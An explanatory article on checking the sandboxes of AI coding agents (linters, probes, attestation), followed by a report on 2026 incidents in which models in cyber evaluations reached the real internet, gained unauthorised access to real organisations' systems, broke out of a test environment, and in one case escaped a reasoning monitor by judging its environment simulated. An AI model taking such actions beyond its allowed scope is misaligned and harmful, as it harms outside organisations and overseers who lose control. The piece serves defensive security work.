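A linter can catch a bad setting before anyone uses it. Apache Magpie's *sandbox-lint* documents one that checks the settings of Claude Code and several other coding agents. For Claude Code, the linter compares a project's settings file with an approved baseline. It ignores the order of hosts or folders, but an added or missing entry fails the check. To change the settings, a developer has to make the same edit in both files, which makes the change harder for a reviewer to miss.

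The linter also applies fixed rules to both files, so a developer cannot get past them by weakening both files together. For example, the sandbox must be on, and the agent must not have read access to `~/.ssh`, where users keep their login keys. The linter also accepts only commands on a short list, which a project can extend, to run outside the sandbox. Blocking only shells would not be enough, because ordinary tools such as `find`, `git` and `make` can also start other programs.

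According to the documentation, a developer can weaken the sandbox on their own machine without changing the shared file. The linter also cannot detect whether the kernel enforces the settings. Checking enforcement requires a probe that attempts a forbidden action.

OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a command, `codex sandbox`, that runs any program under the agent's restrictions without starting the agent. Vaughan's *Codex CLI Security Testing Tools* suggests using it to test those restrictions by trying to read a `.env` file, which often contains secrets, and to connect to a forbidden host. Both attempts should fail.

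But these probes can also fail for reasons other than the sandbox. Reading `.env` fails if the file does not exist, and connecting to Vaughan's forbidden host, `evil.example.com`, fails if there is no such host. Every probe therefore needs a control, in which the same harmless command succeeds outside the sandbox. Vaughan's example of an automated sandbox test runs only `echo`, which prints text and would succeed even if the sandbox restricted nothing.

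Vaughan also notes that Codex's sandbox does not cover MCP or browser tools, so these probes do not test those routes. A result from a build server may not apply to a laptop with an older kernel.

### Reproducible images and remote attestation

Linters and probes do not show which software is running. To check this, the owners can record a hash of the agent's image and confirm that the machine starts an image with the same hash. By itself, a matching hash shows only that the two images are identical. If the build is reproducible, anyone can rebuild the image from the same source code and get the same bytes. Independent builders can then confirm that the image came from that source, so the owners do not have to trust a single build server. But the hash does not cover mounts, tokens or network rules that the runtime adds when it starts the image.

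Measured boot extends this idea to a whole machine. Each component computes the hash of the next one before starting it and sends the hash to a security chip. The chip combines it with the value it already holds:

`new value = H(old value, H(next component))`

H is a cryptographic hash function. Software cannot set the value directly, so the final value depends on every measured component and the order of measurement. If someone replaces the kernel, the final value changes.

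In remote attestation, another computer checks this value. It sends the machine a fresh random number, and the chip signs the number together with its current value. The other computer verifies the signature and compares the value with the expected one. The random number prevents the machine from reusing an old signature. A credential proxy could require this check before it lets the machine use the coding agent's token.

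Attestation identifies the software that the machine loaded, provided that the chip and the first component are trustworthy. It does not show that the software has no faults or that its policy is right. If the measured image includes a policy that wrongly allows the agent to push code, attestation will still succeed. Attestation also does not detect an attacker who takes over the kernel after boot, or a new network rule that no component measures.

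| Evidence | What it establishes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Configuration read from an interface** | The settings that a service reports at that moment | Objects the interface does not list, and settings the service does not enforce |
| **Static linter** | The file follows the linter's rules | Local overrides and faulty enforcement |
| **Probe** | The system blocked a particular action at a particular time | Every action nobody tried |
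| **Reproducible image** | The image came from particular source code | Faults in the source, and settings added at start-up |
| **Measured boot with remote attestation** | The machine loaded particular software | Wrong policies and later changes |

### The misconfigured evaluations of 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that the machines used in some of its cybersecurity tests were connected to the internet, although it had thought they were isolated. In these tests, which ran in environments built by a testing company called Irregular, a model attacks a made-up company's network to find a hidden piece of text. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the prompts told the models they had no internet access. Three models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

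According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic said a misunderstanding with its partner had left the environment online. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* proposes a clearer process for documenting each test's set-up and assumptions. The two companies therefore seem to have had no shared specification that either could have checked the machines against.

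Neither company found the mismatch by checking the environment. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the transcripts of 141,006 of its own test runs. It stopped all cyber evaluations that day and had identified the three incidents by the next day. The earliest was from April. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar objected that nothing suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught them.

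In September, Anthropic reported that its search had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. One of them contained a fourth incident, which had happened in January and was found in August. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. It found no other case as severe.

A transcript can show whether a network is open only if the model tries to connect. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. The connection was presumably open in many other runs in which nothing happened. Probing a harmless outside address before each run would have revealed the open connection. Attestation might have missed it, because a machine can load the right software and still be on the wrong network.

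OpenAI reported that a misconfiguration in the same partner's environments had also left one of its models' tests connected to the internet. Irregular attributes all the disclosures to a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic says each of its July incidents involved a different scenario. This discrepancy affects the repair, because removing one scenario would not fix a network setting that several share. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* noted that Irregular gave few details of its fixes.

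In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company conceded that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that it had paused some training and cyber evaluations. Anthropic also introduced new practices for itself and its partners:

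- The sandbox has no internet access by default, and the evaluators verify its configuration before every evaluation.
- Before a series of runs, the model under test looks for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration and then tries to escape. People supervise it closely, and it has no internet access during this test.
- The prompt specifies which targets and actions are in scope. It gives instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and makes no claims about the environment.
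- A monitor follows the run in real time, alerts a person if the model leaves the agreed scope, and ends the exercise.

The new wording of the prompt protects against a form of drift. The old statement, "You do not have internet access", becomes false if somebody connects the machine, but the new instruction still applies. The false statement was only one cause of the incidents. Anthropic later concluded that its models had also tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that they were on the real internet.

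Monitors can make the same mistake if their information about the environment comes from the model. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the recorded incidents, the new live monitors caught them reliably. But another type of monitor, which checks a model's reasoning after the run, missed one incident because the model had reasoned that its environment was simulated. A monitor therefore needs information about the deployed state that doesn't come from the model.

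Irregular's account shows that a test can become unsafe even if nobody changes it. The fictional company in one scenario had the same name as a real website, which Irregular had overlooked when designing the test. New websites appear all the time, so Irregular now recommends rechecking such names before each run.

In October, The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reported that Anthropic had restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations until it could establish that its safeguards and monitoring were reliable. Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic. For those tests, evaluators have to compare the network rules with an agreed list of hosts and look for any extra hosts, because checking that one forbidden connection fails does not show that the others are blocked.
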